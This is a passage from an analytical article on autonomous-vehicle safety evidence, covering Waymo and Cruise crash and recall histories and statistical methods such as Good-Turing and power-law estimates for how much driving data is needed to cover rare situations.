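None of this shows that driverless cars in general are safe. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for other companies. The round-number totals Tesla has announced aren't enough, because a comparison needs driverless miles for each place and period, counted separately from supervised miles.

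GM's defunct subsidiary Cruise had 41 police-reportable crashes in driverless operation in the institute's data, but without a mileage figure, nobody can tell whether that is many or few. Understanding AI found that Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August through March 2026, but Tesla withholds its descriptions of the crashes. In China, Apollo Go announced in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million driverless miles, but the government publishes no crash data.

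This skews the evidence towards good performance, because companies can withhold high crash rates and have a strong incentive to publish low ones.

### What crash rates leave out

Waymo counts a crash only if something touches its car. In October 2025 one of its cars stopped in a freeway lane near the Golden Gate Bridge, and two other vehicles collided as one of them drove around it. A pickup truck then fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. The comparison excludes this crash, although the stopped Waymo clearly contributed to it. Waymo says police records omit human-driven vehicles in the same position, so it would be unfair to count only Waymo's. That is true, but the comparison misses a real difference if driverless cars stop in odd places more often than people do.

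A crash record also contains little information about how a car behaves after an impact. In Scottsdale, Arizona, in November 2025, a teenager climbed out of a moving Waymo, which braked but ran over his foot at 4 mph. The car stayed on his foot for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted it off. This counts as one injury crash in the statistics, just as it would have if the car had moved away at once.

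The table above leaves out incidents that don't involve a crash, such as a car blocking a junction, delaying a fire engine or illegally passing a stopped school bus, or a near miss in which a cyclist swerves to safety. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Injuries and Disrupt Emergency Services in U.S. Cities* (OECD, 2026), an incident database entry, lists disruption to emergency services and traffic, as well as injuries to test drivers from sudden braking. Waymo's comparison also excludes those injuries, because miles driven with a test driver in the car aren't rider-only miles.

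These omissions matter particularly for the long tail, because a traffic violation or a near miss may be the only sign of a weakness that will eventually hurt someone. A low crash rate can't rule out such weaknesses. The rule that gives RAND's 275 million miles also implies that a kind of disaster that has never happened in 271 million miles could still happen as often as once every 90 million miles. That would be roughly twice a year at Waymo's pace in the spring of 2026, about 17 million miles a month.

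## Which situations have defeated driverless cars, and did the fixes hold?

The situations in which driverless cars fail become known mainly through accident investigations, recall filings and complaints from people such as school officials. A fix has held if the cars still encounter the situation and now handle it correctly. This is hard to establish because failures can also stop when the company keeps its cars away from the situation, or when the situation is too rare to have recurred.

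### Uber and Cruise

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The safety driver was looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software variously classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using the record of her earlier movement, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, then waited another second because Uber had added a delay to stop false alarms from triggering the brakes.

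The car failed because Uber's design made no allowance for pedestrians away from crossings, not because the situation was rare. People cross roads that way every day. Uber removed the delay and changed how the software tracked objects. It then replayed the crash recording through the new version, which started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This showed that the new software could handle one recorded scene. Uber sold its self-driving unit in December 2020, before it had tested the change on the road at any large scale.

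The crash that ended Cruise's driverless service was much more unusual. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. The software then misread the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise recalled 950 cars for an update that would keep them stationary after a crash like this one.

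Cruise estimated in its recall filing that, without the update, a similar crash could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the rule of three used in RAND's calculation, a fleet would have to drive 30 million to 300 million miles without a repeat to show with 95% confidence that the failure had become rarer than Cruise's estimate. Cruise never drove that far; California had already suspended its driverless permits, accusing the company of misrepresenting safety information.

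A related fault appeared 19 months later at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. In May 2025 a scooter rider ran into an empty Zoox in San Francisco and fell to the ground beside it. The car began to move again and finished its turn before stopping, but didn't touch the rider a second time. Zoox updated its software and issued a recall. Every developer knew about the Cruise crash by then, but Zoox's software apparently still failed to account for the danger of moving off next to an injured person.

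### School buses

School buses are a better test of whether a fix works because cars meet them every school day and many buses have cameras that record passing vehicles. Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past buses showing these signals.

NHTSA opened the first federal investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), on 17 October after video from Atlanta showed a Waymo going around a bus as children got off. On 3 December, NHTSA formally requested details of similar incidents.

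Waymo traced the fault to a feature meant to keep its cars from holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. According to Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the feature had not caused this behaviour until a software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. That release changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. Afterwards, the software could treat a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make the car drive on to get out of its way.

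A software update had made Waymo's cars less safe around buses with flashing lights. Koopman and others had warned of this danger when they argued against counting test miles driven on old software as evidence that new software is safe. In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove past it. Engineers found the cause in October, and between 5 and 17 November Waymo sent every affected car another update, which stopped the software from ranking getting out of the way above staying put for flashing lights. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

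Waymo announced a recall on 5 December. It told reporters that it considered its recent fixes sufficient and would not suspend service around schools, despite a request from authorities in Texas (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)). The filing shows that the December recall and the November update were the same fix, though news coverage sometimes treats them as two attempts. All 3,067 recalled cars already had the new software.

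Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses illegally in Austin. On 20 November the school district's lawyers wrote that five violations had occurred since a letter from Waymo on 5 November, though some may have involved cars still waiting for the update. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., and Waymo disagreed. The district helped Waymo gather data on the district's buses, as Wired reported in March 2026. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, up from 19 in November, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Schools in Atlanta recorded six. In one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)).

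At least one of the later violations had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming bus on the morning of 12 January. The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop. The November update might not have prevented this violation even if it worked as Waymo intended.

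On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) into 2,895 Waymo cars to examine whether an earlier remedy was adequate. NHTSA said it did so because most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the date on which Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March (Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026)).

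The fix may have worked even if most of the incidents happened after it. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the update was complete, while almost a year passed between the update and the query. If 40 incidents had happened in the first period and 60 in the second, the monthly rate would have fallen by about three-quarters. NHTSA keeps the real total confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the actual change.

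Waymo's reply makes the November update look worse, though. If incidents stopped along with the citations in March, nearly all those after the update happened in less than four months, including the winter holidays, so the rate can't have fallen much until some later change took effect. Most likely, the first fix was incomplete and later work helped a good deal. Citations are an imperfect measure, since the first known violation didn't lead to one and schools were closed for much of the summer. But the fleet received 12 citations in seven weeks during the autumn of 2025, so none in several months of school would be a real improvement.

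NHTSA is also investigating the Santa Monica crash of 23 January 2026, in which the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. The crash may not count as a failure, because Waymo estimates that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph, more than twice the speed at which its car did. But that estimate comes from Waymo's own model, and a careful driver might have been going more slowly outside a school at drop-off time.

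### Freeway work zones

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, so its cars had much less experience there than on city streets. In 2026 they repeatedly drove into closed lanes, and each round of changes came before another set of incidents:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What Waymo changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix | Limited freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures |
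| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction | Restricted freeway driving again, updated the software from 16 June and issued a recall |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents involving closed freeway lanes | Updated the software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed | Halted freeway driving everywhere and issued another recall |

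The first two rows come from Waymo's filing for the June recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, the cars failed to recognise the signs. Waymo said that in the Bay Area the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or may have failed to recognise the work zone. The first explanation resembles the school bus fault, in which a sensible aim also outweighed a more important one.

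Waymo's June remedy improved the cars' recognition of work zones, gave work zones priority over other hazards, and made the cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. It also improved their response to emergency vehicles, steered them away from planned closures, and gave remote workers more ways to help. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes an incident in May that probably prompted the emergency-vehicle change, in which a robotaxi carried a couple through a work zone at speed with police in pursuit. Waymo began returning its cars to freeways on 25 June.

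The November recall filing covers the autumn incidents. According to the passage Wilkins quotes, three cars entered lanes "marked with cones as being closed for construction" a few days after the 6 November update. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) described an incursion into an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame, which appears to be the same incident. In the same week, a Waymo tried to get past a police car that was deliberately holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

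The DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". It noted that these incidents happened after the restrictions and corrective actions of May (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). The ban lasts until Waymo can show that its corrections work. Waymo then halted freeway driving nationwide, which affected five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

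The November recall covers cars with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation systems. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts it at 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet. Some reports give 3,871, but the June filing shows that this figure is from the earlier recall, which covered only fifth-generation cars that could drive on freeways without a driver.

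Waymo says the closed-lane incidents in the November recall caused no collisions or injuries, and it calls the recalls standard steps in refining its technology as it moves into more complex driving. It was still working on a remedy when it filed the recall (Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026)).

This is the clearest case of a failure that returned after a fix, but the June update may still have helped. The reported autumn incidents begin on 1 October, about three months after the cars went back to freeways, and Waymo was expanding throughout that time. Without figures for how many work zones the cars passed correctly, nobody outside the company can say whether the failure rate fell. The rate didn't matter to the DMV, because the cars were still driving into work-zone lanes, some of which had road workers in them.

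Cones and closed lanes are common on American freeways, but work zones differ in where the cones start, how far apart they stand, whether a sign is visible from the ramp, and whether the closure is on the map. A developer could record thousands of work zones and still lack the particular layout that leads a car to drive between two cones.

### Flooded roads and police hand signals

The flooded-road recall began with an incident on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed down but kept going. Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), describes this as a fault on higher-speed roads that affects all 3,791 cars across both generations of its system.

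The car recognised the hazard well enough to slow down but didn't respond correctly, so this case differs somewhat from the gap Koopman described for flooded roads. More pictures of flooded roads might not have helped, because the software also had to treat possible deep water as a reason to stop, even on a fast road where stopping has its own dangers.

Waymo responded the same day by using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the recall in May. These interim restrictions narrow the operational design domain, so they can prevent accidents without making the cars any better at handling floods. They also depend on predicting where the water will be, and could fail if a water main burst on a dry day.

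The hand-signal recall, which Waymo filed together with the closed-lane recall on 19 November, also followed a very specific event. A Waymo at a junction was obeying a police officer's directions when something briefly hid the officer from view. The car didn't stay stopped, and a collision followed. Human drivers have little trouble with this, because they remember the officer is there and assume the last instruction still applies. Waymo completed a software update on 6 November, before it filed the recall. A month is far too short to judge the update, because it is tested only when a car meets an officer directing traffic and then loses sight of that officer at the wrong moment.

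Officers directing traffic are fairly common in a large city, but this sequence is rare. The Cruise crash was also an unusual sequence of ordinary events. Fixes for such rare cases are the hardest to check, because the fleet may drive for years before the situation recurs.

### When many cars fail at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and left traffic lights dark across much of the city. Waymo's cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service that evening.

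A dead traffic light is a familiar situation for these cars. Waymo said its software treats one as a four-way stop, and that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent a request to a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. With so many signals out at once, the requests arrived faster than workers could answer them, and the waiting cars held up the traffic behind them.

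The failure came from the number of cars in the same position, since no single car did anything very strange. Testing one car at one dark traffic signal a thousand times would not have revealed it. A developer would have had to simulate the whole fleet and its support staff during a blackout. Waymo then gave its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. Only another large blackout can show whether this is enough.

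The freeway incidents also came in clusters. Waymo's two recall filings list 24 events, and 15 of them happened on three days: five in Phoenix on 19 April, seven in the Bay Area on 18 May and three on 9 November. The cars run the same software and often take the same routes, so when one misreads a closure, the next is likely to misread it too. These failures clearly weren't independent, contrary to the assumption behind the formulas for counting test miles.

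Clustering makes the fault easy to notice. Waymo met the day after the seven Bay Area incidents and restricted freeway driving. Human drivers who make the same mistake do so separately, and nobody can correct them all with an update. But the company needs a way to stop the whole fleet from repeating an error while it works out the cause. In April, May and November it did this by taking cars off freeways.

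### Fixes that appear to have held

Fixes that work attract little attention, because nothing happens afterwards. Waymo's earlier recalls provide a few candidates.

In Phoenix in December 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out across two lanes. A Waymo predicted the pickup's path wrongly and hit it. The tow truck carried on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Waymo updated its fleet within about a month and recalled 444 cars. None of its later recalls involves a towed vehicle, although its cars have since driven about 30 times as far as they had before the crashes. If the fault were still there, another such collision would probably have happened by now, but this is uncertain because the original collision rate is based on a single tow truck.

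Collisions with gates and chains are stronger evidence of whether a fix held, because they happened more often. Between 2022 and late 2024, Waymo's cars had at least 16 minor collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, which are thin and easy for sensors to miss. Waymo released new software in November 2024 and recalled 1,212 cars the following May. At the old rate of roughly 16 collisions in 50 million miles, the fleet would have had about 70 more by June 2026. NHTSA closed its investigation of these and other incidents in July 2025, and Waymo has issued no further recall over barriers. Some minor collisions may have gone unreported because the rules on minor damage changed in 2025, but it is unlikely that 70 did.

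In a third case, an empty Waymo hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley in May 2024. The software had treated the pole as something that would cause little damage, and the map showed no hard edge to the road there. Waymo changed the software and the map and recalled 672 cars. Again, no similar recall has followed.

These fixes may have worked because they dealt with physical objects. The correct response to a gate, a pole or a towed truck is almost always to avoid hitting it. The failures that came back involve rules and other people's intentions. Whether a car may enter a lane depends on the cones, and whether it may pass a school bus depends on the lights and the stop arm. But these are only a handful of cases, and frequency could also explain the difference. Cities have many school buses, so a fix that works 99% of the time would still produce visible failures, while an equally reliable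 fix for the rarer towed trucks would appear to work every time.

Even when a fix has held, the public record rarely shows whether retraining was responsible. The school bus update changed which of two aims took priority. The June freeway remedy combined better recognition with new priorities, lower speeds, information about closures and more help from remote workers. The pole recall involved a map, and the flood recall changed only where the cars could go. Waymo's filings describe what each update was supposed to do but seldom how engineers produced it. Outsiders can therefore judge whether a set of changes removed a failure, but not whether more training examples alone would have done so.

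## How much more data does each further gain in coverage need?

Even if every fix held, fixing failures one at a time would make a car much safer only if there were few enough kinds of failure to find. Koopman (2018) illustrated this with two imaginary worlds in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop. In both, a car has one unsafe surprise per million miles, and its developer drives a billion test miles, which Koopman estimates is about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

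Suppose first that there are only 100 kinds of surprise, and the car meets each kind once every 100 million miles on average. Each kind then occurs about ten times during the test. The chance of missing any particular kind is e^(−10), or about one in 22,000, so the developer almost certainly finds all 100 and may then be able to fix them.

Now suppose there are 100,000 kinds of surprise, and the car meets each one once in 100 billion miles. The test still produces about 1,000 surprises, but nearly all are of different kinds, and they cover only 1% of the kinds that exist. If the developer fixes every one, the car goes from one surprise per million miles to one per 1.01 million.

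The two developers can tell which world they are in from how often surprises repeat, but not from the starting surprise rate or the distance driven, which are the same for both.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

Statisticians have a simple way to turn this repetition into a number. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, is

unseen mass ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations).

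If an observation's kind appears nowhere else in the data, that observation would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. The share of such observations is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be new.

With 100,000 kinds of surprise, the 1,000 surprises in the test would include about 990 kinds seen once and five seen twice. The developer would then estimate that 990/1,000, or about 99%, of future surprises will be of a kind not yet seen. With 100 kinds, almost certainly none would appear exactly once, and the estimate would be zero. The developer can therefore distinguish the two cases without knowing how many kinds exist.

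Related formulas look further ahead, less reliably. The Good–Toulmin estimate predicts how many new kinds will appear if the developer collects t times as much data again:

new kinds ≈ t × f₁ − t² × f₂ + t³ × f₃ − …,

where f₁ is the number of kinds seen once, f₂ the number seen twice, and so on. For another billion miles, t is 1 and the forecast is 985 new kinds, which is correct for Koopman's example. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) notes that the estimate performs well up to a doubling of the data but can become unstable beyond that. At t = 10, a single kind that happened to appear five times would add 100,000 to the forecast.

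Estimating the total number of kinds is harder still. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats software testing as a search for undiscovered species and uses an estimator from ecology, due to Anne Chao. The basic version adds f₁²/(2 × f₂) to the number of kinds already seen, where f₁ is the number of kinds seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. In Koopman's example this gives about 99,000, very close to the truth. But the estimate is sensitive to the number of kinds seen twice, which was five. If chance had produced three such kinds, the estimate would be 166,000, and with eight it would be 62,000. The estimator also works this well here only because all the kinds are equally common. When they aren't, it gives only a lower bound.

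### What counts as a new kind?

All these estimates depend on how finely one divides situations into kinds. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) demonstrate this in *Blind-Spot Mass* with recordings from motion sensors worn during everyday activities. Sorting 1,533 five-second recordings by activity gave 14 kinds. Adding sensor tilt made 44, and adding movement intensity made 78. With a still finer division of the same recordings, about 95% of the probability lay in kinds with fewer than five recordings.

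A driving developer can also choose how finely to divide conditions into categories. If the only categories are "dry road" and "wet road", a damp road will go into one of them and never count as new, whereas if the categories include the exact angle of the sun, every mile is new. Neither choice produces an estimate that would help anyone decide whether to release a car.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a more useful definition, which lets a developer count a failure as new if the existing fixes would not have prevented it. By this definition, a Waymo that passes a school bus because a remote worker gave the wrong answer is a new kind of failure, even though the company already had a software fix to keep its cars from passing school buses.

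A developer who checks the estimate every week and stops as soon as it looks good will sometimes stop on a lucky week. To address this, Li and colleagues also give an upper limit on the unseen mass that stays valid however often the developer checks. They tested their method on about 5,000 recorded sessions of AI coding agents, whose failures they sorted into 538 kinds. At first, the chance that the next session would show a new kind of failure was about 15%. The method needed about 3,000 sessions on average to establish that this chance had fallen below 10%.

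They also point out that no amount of testing chosen in advance can guarantee a low unseen mass. However long the test is, there could be so many kinds of failure, each so rare, that the test misses nearly all of them. The developer has to look at the results to find out whether the unseen mass is low. The unseen mass also doesn't measure harm, because a failure that scrapes a bumper counts the same as one that kills somebody.

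Developers have to consider this question because a safety standard quoted in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) requires them to show, with sufficient confidence, that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable.

### Testing whether a list of scenarios is complete

In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) propose a rule for when to stop collecting data. They base it on the coupon collector's problem, the problem of working out how many packets of football stickers a person must buy to complete the album.

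The developer sorts recorded driving into types such as "lane change" and "cut-in", measures how common each is, and adds an imaginary undiscovered type with a chosen probability, for example one in 10,000. A computer then draws types at random until every one has appeared. Repeating this many times shows how many draws are enough in 95% or 99% of cases. If the real data contains more samples than that, any missing type is probably rarer than one in 10,000.

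A threshold of one in 10,000 required about 30,000 samples at 95% confidence and 46,000 at 99%. The 95% figure follows the rule of three used in the RAND calculation, since 3 divided by 1/10,000 is 30,000. More samples are needed when some known types are very rare. With a threshold of one in 1,000, three of the four test distributions needed about 3,000 samples, but the fourth, which had 15 very rare types, needed 46,000.

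This last feature would keep a developer in Koopman's world of 100,000 surprises from mistaking 1,000 surprises for a complete list. The developer would have to draw nearly 10,000 surprises to expect to see all the known kinds again.

But the safeguard works only if somebody recognises each odd event as a new type. Hauer and colleagues based one of their four distributions on real driving, and the other three were invented. They acknowledge that new types could not be recognised in the one based on real driving, because its creators had defined six types by hand and assigned everything to one of them. They also warn that collecting more data in flat country is unlikely to reveal what happens in the mountains.

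Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, applied the rule to real traffic that a drone had filmed on German motorways. A neural network sorted three-second scenes into categories, and the researchers calculated how many scenes a complete dataset would need. They had 9,841 for training:

| Categories | Scenes needed to rule out a missing type of 1 in 1,000 | Scenes needed to rule out a missing type of 1 in 10,000 |
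| --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 |

By the easier standard, the dataset was complete with 64 categories but only a third of the necessary size with 128. No one has an objective way to choose between them, and Roßberg and colleagues call for better measures. They also balanced the data to contain about equal numbers of left lane changes, right lane changes and cars staying in lane, so its frequencies don't match those on the road. The network's input was only the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles, so a mattress in the road would have shown up only through the swerves of the cars around it.

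This is still the more realistic of the two tests. It shows that covering even ordinary motorway traffic, with no pedestrians or junctions, can take several times more data once the categories become moderately detailed.

### When rare situations differ in rarity

In Koopman's example, all surprises are equally rare, so with 100,000 kinds, every 69 billion miles would halve the unseen mass. Real situations probably vary enormously in how rare they are. A developer would then find the more common ones early, and those that remain would be increasingly rare.

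A standard way to describe this is a power law. Rank the situations from the most common to the rarest, and suppose that the one in position i has probability

p_i ∝ i^(−β), with β greater than 1.

A smaller β means a heavier tail, with more of the probability far down the list. The tenth situation is 100 times rarer than the first when β is 2, but only about 18 times rarer when β is 1.25.

After T observations, the developer has probably seen the situations with a probability above about 1/T and missed most of those below it. The boundary is at the rank k where k^(−β) is about 1/T, so k grows as T^(1/β). The unseen mass is the sum of all the probabilities beyond k, which is proportional to k^(1−β). Substituting for k gives

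unseen mass ∝ T^(−(β−1)/β).

Halving the unseen mass requires 2^(β/(β−1)) times as much data, which is 4 times as much when β is 2, 8 times when β is 1.5, and 32 times when β is 1.25.

Suppose that after 10 million miles, one mile in 100 still contains a kind of situation not seen before. Reducing that rate to one in 1,000 takes a billion miles in total if β is 2, but a trillion if β is 1.25. Waymo would need about 4,900 years to drive a trillion miles at its pace in the spring of 2026.

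In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) derives the same exponent more carefully. His imaginary learner is a lookup table that answers correctly if it has seen the exact case before and fails otherwise. Even with perfect memory, it improves very slowly when the tail is heavy, so slow progress alone is not evidence of a badly designed learner.

Novikov (2026) reaches the same relationship in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, using a general model of how people, animals and machines gain experience. He concludes that the shape of a learning curve depends mainly on how often different situations occur, and less on who or what is learning.

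### Is seeing a rare case enough to learn it?

The lookup table needs only one example of a situation, but a neural network may need many. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026), Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, Mobileye's chief technology officer and chief executive, argue that this number increases as the situation becomes rarer.

Their argument starts from the observation that ordinary driving situations often have several correct responses. A driver behind a slow lorry may overtake or stay behind, and the recording shows only one choice. Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent, in which each example or small batch slightly adjusts the network's parameters. If half the recordings show overtaking and half show staying behind, the adjustments push in opposite directions and cancel out on average. At any moment, though, some random drift remains, and it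 also disturbs the parameters that the network needs for rare situations.

Consider a rare case that makes up a share p of the examples:

1. After T examples, the network has seen the case about p × T times. Each time, the adjustment goes in the right direction, so the signal grows as p × T.
2. The ordinary examples push the same parameter up and down at random. The total drift from T random pushes grows as √T. In a network with d input dimensions, only about 1/√d of each push affects the direction that matters for this case, so the noise grows as √(T/d).
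3. The network learns the case reliably when the signal is at least as large as the noise, which requires T to be at least about 1/(d × p²).

If a case occurs once in a million examples and d is 1,000, it has probably appeared in the training data after a million examples, but the signal is 1 and the noise is about 32. The two become equal only after a billion examples, when the case has appeared about 1,000 times.

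Combining this with the power law doubles the exponent, so that halving the error takes 2^(2β/(β−1)) times the data:

| β | Data needed to halve the unseen mass | Data needed to halve the error if rare cases must overcome the noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 times | 16 times |
| 1.5 | 8 times | 64 times |
| 1.25 | 32 times | 1,024 times |

If this applied to real driving systems, collecting more ordinary driving data would be a nearly hopeless way to handle the tail. The mechanism is plausible and resembles Liu and Feng's curse of rarity, in which uneventful examples also drown out the dangerous ones. But there are several reasons to doubt that the numbers apply outside the example.

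Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua analyse a network with a single hidden layer and report no training runs. They only conjecture that deeper networks would do worse. Their calculation also seems to overstate the noise. In the solution their network is supposed to reach, the hidden units that handle rare cases switch off when an ordinary example appears. Units of this type are not adjusted while they are off, so the noise should fade as the network approaches the solution, but they assume in their derivation that it continues at full strength.

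The limit in their example comes from the training method. Each rare case has a single fixed answer, so a lookup table could learn it from one sighting. They describe the result as an "information-theoretic" limit, which is wrong for this example because it would mean that the data doesn't contain enough information to do better.

A developer can also change the mix of training examples. If triggers or repetition make a rare case ten times as common in training, the formula requires one hundredth as many examples. In the toy network, replaying one recording 1,000 times would help as much as meeting the case 1,000 times on the road. Replay helps less in practice because real situations vary more, but few developers train on driving in its natural proportions. The developer still has to find the case once, and the smaller multiples in the table apply to that search.

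The comparison with language models is also doubtful. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua cite the "Chinchilla law", a formula for how language models improve with data, as evidence that error falls with an exponent below 0.1. They calculate that a hundredfold improvement would take 10^20 times as much data. But the Chinchilla researchers' own fit, published in 2022, has an exponent of about 0.28 for data, after subtracting a constant for the error that no amount of data removes. With that exponent, the same improvement takes about 14 million times as much data, which is still an enormous amount.

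Mobileye also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. In the article, it argues against relying on a single network that learns to drive by imitating people, and it ends by directing readers to its own Meteor system. The argument may still be right, but it is best read as a warning about training one large network on unselected driving, which is a narrower claim than a law about learning from rare events.

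### How heavy is the tail of driving?

More driving is an expensive solution if β is 2 and a hopeless one if β is 1.25, and nobody has established which value is closer to the truth. Koopman also marked the heavy tail as uncertain, with a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on the slide that followed his two worlds.

The published measurements measure different things. Waymo searched 6.4 million miles of driving and classed 0.03% of it as long-tail. This gives the total size of the tail but not how it is divided among kinds of situation, of which there could be a hundred or a hundred thousand.

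In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) found heavy tails in real traffic. They trained a network to predict how cars would accelerate and measured how far the actual acceleration deviated from the prediction. Deviations of more than five standard deviations were, on average, about 70,000 times as common as a normal distribution would imply. A power law fitted much better, but its exponent varied widely between datasets. Far out in the tail, doubling the size of a deviation made it about 20 times rarer in Waymo's data but only 2.4 times rarer in Argoverse 2, another American dataset.

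This is useful for building realistic simulated traffic, but it measures how extreme a movement is, while β depends on how many different situations there are. Hard braking for a dog and hard braking for a mattress could be identical in this data, and a police officer's hand signal might not show up at all.

The scaling laws that driving researchers have published also don't give a reliable estimate of β, because the estimate depends on what causes the error. In Zheng and colleagues' study, open-loop error fell with an exponent of 0.188. If the error came only from unseen situations, β would be about 1.23. If it came from the noise that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe, β would be about 1.6. The curve may also have nothing to do with rare situations. Novikov shows that three different mechanisms produce learning curves with the same shape, so the mechanism can't be identified from the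 curve alone.

A direct measurement would need:

- a fixed rule for when two situations are of the same kind, preferably whether the same fix would handle both;
- a random sample of driving, because triggers record only the kinds of trouble they can detect;
- a count of how many kinds appear once, twice and so on, repeated as the record grows from perhaps 10 million miles to 100 million and then a billion.

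If the share of observations that are new falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of the data, the tail follows a power law and the percentage gives β. A company with a large fleet could measure this, although reviewing the random sample would be expensive.

Even a good measurement would be hard to extrapolate. Hutter shows that if situations come in groups of very different rarity, the error can fall quickly while the learner works through one group, then more slowly when only a rarer group remains. A developer's unseen mass could therefore fall rapidly for a billion miles and then start to fall much more slowly.

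### What generalisation changes

Every calculation so far assumes that a car learns nothing about one kind of situation from another. Novikov lists this assumption as a limitation of his model, and it is clearly false for driving, since a car that has learned to avoid sofas and ladders will probably avoid a mattress too.

The chance of failure is therefore smaller than the unseen mass. Pal and colleagues split a system's overall accuracy into its accuracy on well-covered cases and its accuracy on the rest. Applied to failures, with U as the unseen mass, this becomes

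failure rate = (1 − U) × (failure rate in seen situations) + U × (failure rate in unseen situations).

If 1% of miles contain something new but the car handles 99.9% of new things correctly, new situations cause a failure only once in 100,000 miles. Existing cars must already generalise to some extent. At the rate of long-tail driving Waymo found in its logs, its 271 million driverless miles would have included about 87,000 long-tail miles, yet its cars had 183 injury crashes in total, and other drivers caused many of those.

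Generalisation could greatly change the result in Koopman's example. Suppose that fixing one surprise also fixes 99 related ones, so that the 100,000 kinds form 1,000 groups. A billion test miles would then reveal about 63% of the groups. After those fixes, the car would encounter one surprise per 2.7 million miles, compared with one per 1.01 million without generalisation. If each fix covered 1,000 kinds, the developer would have only 100 groups to find, as in the easy case.

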